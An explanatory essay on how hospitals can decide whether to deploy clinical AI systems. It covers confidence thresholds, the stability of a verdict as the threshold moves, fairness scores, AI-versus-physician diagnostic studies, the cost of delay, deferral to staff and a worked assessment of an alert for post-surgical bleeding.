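In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue that two systems with the same observed accuracy can deserve different verdicts. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomised rollout, so it can compare patients with and without it. The hospital also logs when clinicians overrule the model, monitors for drift and keeps records that outsiders can check. At hospital B, clinicians use the model when they find it helpful, and the hospital has only the accuracy figure.

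Srivastava and Sah's rule is to take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf(D | E) is the confidence that the evidence E justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a level that rises with the stakes. Hospital A may be able to justify continuing, while hospital B needs more evidence or tighter limits on use.

The argument is strong because a model that never flags anyone would also score 94% if 6% of patients had the condition. Unlike hospital B's accuracy figure, hospital A's comparison would expose such a model. Srivastava and Sah also separate permission to operate from the case for continued funding, which would help a committee assessing a system that is harmless but achieves nothing.

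The confidence figure is much harder to obtain. Srivastava and Sah want it to be calibrated, so that decisions made with 95% confidence turn out right about 95% of the time. But a hospital that approves four systems a year has only 20 results after five years. If 18 of those decisions turn out well, the hospital's true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The hospital also never learns whether the systems it refused would have worked. Srivastava and Sah say that their framework is untested, does not settle how to combine evidence on safety, fairness and value, and does not deal with people who manipulate the evidence.

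Srivastava and Sah also leave the choice of τ to the organisation. One way to set it is to treat confidence as the probability p that the system does more good than harm, although they define confidence more broadly. If L is the loss from a wrong approval and G is the loss from a wrong refusal, approval is better when p > L/(L + G). If L is nine times G, τ is 90%. If the present method is worse, a wrong refusal does more harm, and if L is then only three times G, τ falls to 75%.

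### Checking that the verdict is stable

A deployment verdict is fragile if it depends on the exact decision threshold. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes measuring how much fairness measures disagree and how quickly that disagreement changes as the threshold moves. In a face recognition test, the verdict was "blocked" at thresholds of 0.20–0.35, "restricted" at 0.72–0.78 and "deployable" at 0.78–0.90, with two other verdicts between "blocked" and "restricted". For a system deployed at 0.79, lowering the threshold slightly would change the verdict to "restricted".

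Alsayed also combines the disagreement, the threshold sensitivity and the gaps in error rates between groups into a weighted assurance score. The table compares the original model with two attempts to repair it.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | Assurance score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 30 points | 69 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
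| Balanced training batches | 79.9% | 21 points | 42 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| More weight on hard cases | 75.1% | 30 points | 70 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

The last version is less accurate than the original and has a slightly larger gap in false negatives, yet it gets a higher score and a milder verdict because the fairness measures disagreed a little less about it. This again shows the weakness of weighted totals, in which a gain on one measure can offset losses on others. Alsayed set the weights by judgement and does not state them. No set of non-negative weights reproduces all the scores from the published formula, because any weights that give the original 0.48 give the second version at most about 0.68.

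The stability check is still worth using without the score. A deployer can recalculate the error counts and workload at thresholds slightly above and below the planned one, then check whether the system still meets every minimum requirement. But stability doesn't show that a system is good, since results would also be perfectly stable around a threshold so high that the system flags nobody.

### Comparing a system with people

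If staff would otherwise make the decision, the assessment should include their errors. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for information and orders tests in simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials; 22% without |
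| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These are large differences, and allowing physicians to look things up made the comparison fairer. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose written cases better than a physician working alone, and they justify a trial in a hospital. They do not show whether patients would get better treatment or live longer, or whether the system would beat a team of specialists. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

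In another study, which used real emergency cases, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Using real cases answers part of the objection to simulations, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice could not affect them. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models only as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients.

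Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients would be worse off under the system. Suppose a system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and physicians are right in 470. If physicians would have been right in 60 of the 200 cases the system gets wrong, replacing them would correct 390 diagnoses but introduce 60 new errors. That is probably an improvement, unless the 60 errors are missed heart attacks and most of the 390 corrections involve minor conditions. The hospital should also test physicians working with the system, since it could use both.

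### The cost of waiting

Slow assessment can also lead to deaths. Antera News (2025) cites a US health agency's estimate that emergency rooms misdiagnose 7.4 million people a year, causing death or permanent disability in 1 in 350 patients. The estimate doesn't show how many of these patients an AI system would have helped, but it shows that keeping the present method also puts patients at risk. Committees can easily overlook this risk because deaths that a new system would have prevented are hard to tell apart from other deaths, whereas a death it caused may lead to an inquiry.

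Suppose a hospital expects to use an alert for five years. The hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the alert would prevent seven deaths a year and a 20% chance that it would cause seven a year.

| Choice | Average lives saved over five years |
|---|---|
| Start now and never check | 21 |
| Wait six months for a trial that settles the question | 25 |
| Wait two years for the same trial | 17 |
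| Start now, with monitoring that would reveal the harm within a year | 27 |

Only a short trial is worth the delay here. Starting now with monitoring does slightly better than a trial of either length, provided the monitoring works. The calculation also assumes that a death the alert causes is no worse than one it fails to prevent, which many patients and doctors would dispute.

### Options between yes and no

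A committee can approve a system for the cases where the evidence is good. The tiers in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* include research only, use with a person checking the critical parts, and automatic handling of low-risk cases that the organisation has specified in advance.

Another option is to have the system pass uncertain cases to staff. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them among the 200 cases where it is least certain. If staff decide those 200 cases and get 50 wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 90. If they get 70 wrong, total errors rise to 110. The deployer has to measure how well staff do on the deferred cases, which are harder than average. It should also check whose cases are delayed, because a model may be uncertain more often about groups that were rare in its training data. Deferral does not correct errors the model makes with high confidence.

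*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers another compromise, in which an organisation sends 90% of cases to a better but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. The mixture may satisfy everyone's limit on total risk, but the people sent to the riskier model still face its full risk, so the method is unsuitable when the limit is meant to protect each person.

Time-limited approval is useful because evidence goes out of date. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this by assuming that confidence falls by a constant proportion each month. If it starts at 95%, falls by 1% a month and must stay above 90%, the approval should last about five months. They stress that the formula is only an illustration, since real changes are often sudden. An expiry date therefore needs to be combined with rules for immediate suspension.

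### One alert, assessed on every dimension

Suppose a hospital wants an alert for internal bleeding after surgery. In a four-month silent trial, 100 patients bled, and staff found 50 of them in time. The alert flagged 75 in time. These included 35 whom staff found late, but the alert missed 10 whom staff found in time. A two-month pilot on other patients then tested how staff responded to the alert. The hospital had set its requirements before seeing any results.

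| Dimension | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | Sets the depth of review | A missed bleed can kill | Full review |
| Benefit | At least 20 more patients per 100 found in time | 35 more, if ordinary checks continue | Met |
| Workload | At most 8 alerts a day | 5 a day, one in eight correct | Met |
| Stability | Requirements hold at slightly different thresholds | 4 to 7 alerts a day; benefit still above 20 | Met |
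| Errors by group | At least 60% flagged in every group | 4 of 10 patients with severe kidney disease; 71 of 90 others | Can't tell |
| Explanations | Help staff to reject false alarms | Staff did equally well with scrambled explanations | Not met; not counted as a safeguard |
| Staff response | 90% of flagged patients examined within 15 minutes | 288 of 300 | Met |
| Hazards | Staff know when the alert has stopped working | It went silent when laboratory results stopped arriving | Not met |
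| Control | Someone on every shift can switch it off | Staff did so in every drill and returned to manual checks | Met |
| Challenge | Patients can call a doctor whatever the alert shows | A doctor came after all 12 test calls | Met |
| Outside audit | A recount from the original records agrees | 74 patients flagged in time instead of 75 | Met |
| Monitoring | Complete log and a fixed model version | Both in place | Met |

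The hospital should not start using the alert yet. Its silence could reassure staff while a patient is bleeding, and no level of accuracy makes up for that. Once the supplier has added a clear warning and the hospital has tested it, the committee should approve the alert for nine months for patients without severe kidney disease. The explanations don't have to delay the launch, because the case for using the alert doesn't depend on them.

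For patients with severe kidney disease, the true share of bleeds that the alert flags could be from 12% to 74%. A false alarm could also lead to a scan using a dye harmful to their kidneys. The alert should keep running silently for this group while staff continue their usual checks. If four similar hospitals share their records with this one, the five together should see about 50 more bleeds in this group within four months, enough to estimate the share to within about 14 percentage points.

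The hospital sees about 300 bleeds a year. If it refused the alert altogether, staff would be late to find roughly 100 of these patients whom the alert could have flagged in time. Approving the alert for everyone would expose kidney patients to extra scans on the evidence of ten cases.

The approval also requires nurses to keep their current observation schedule, because the alert misses some patients they currently find. If monitoring shows that nurses are finding fewer of those patients, the hospital should suspend the alert, even if the model is still as accurate as it was in the trial.
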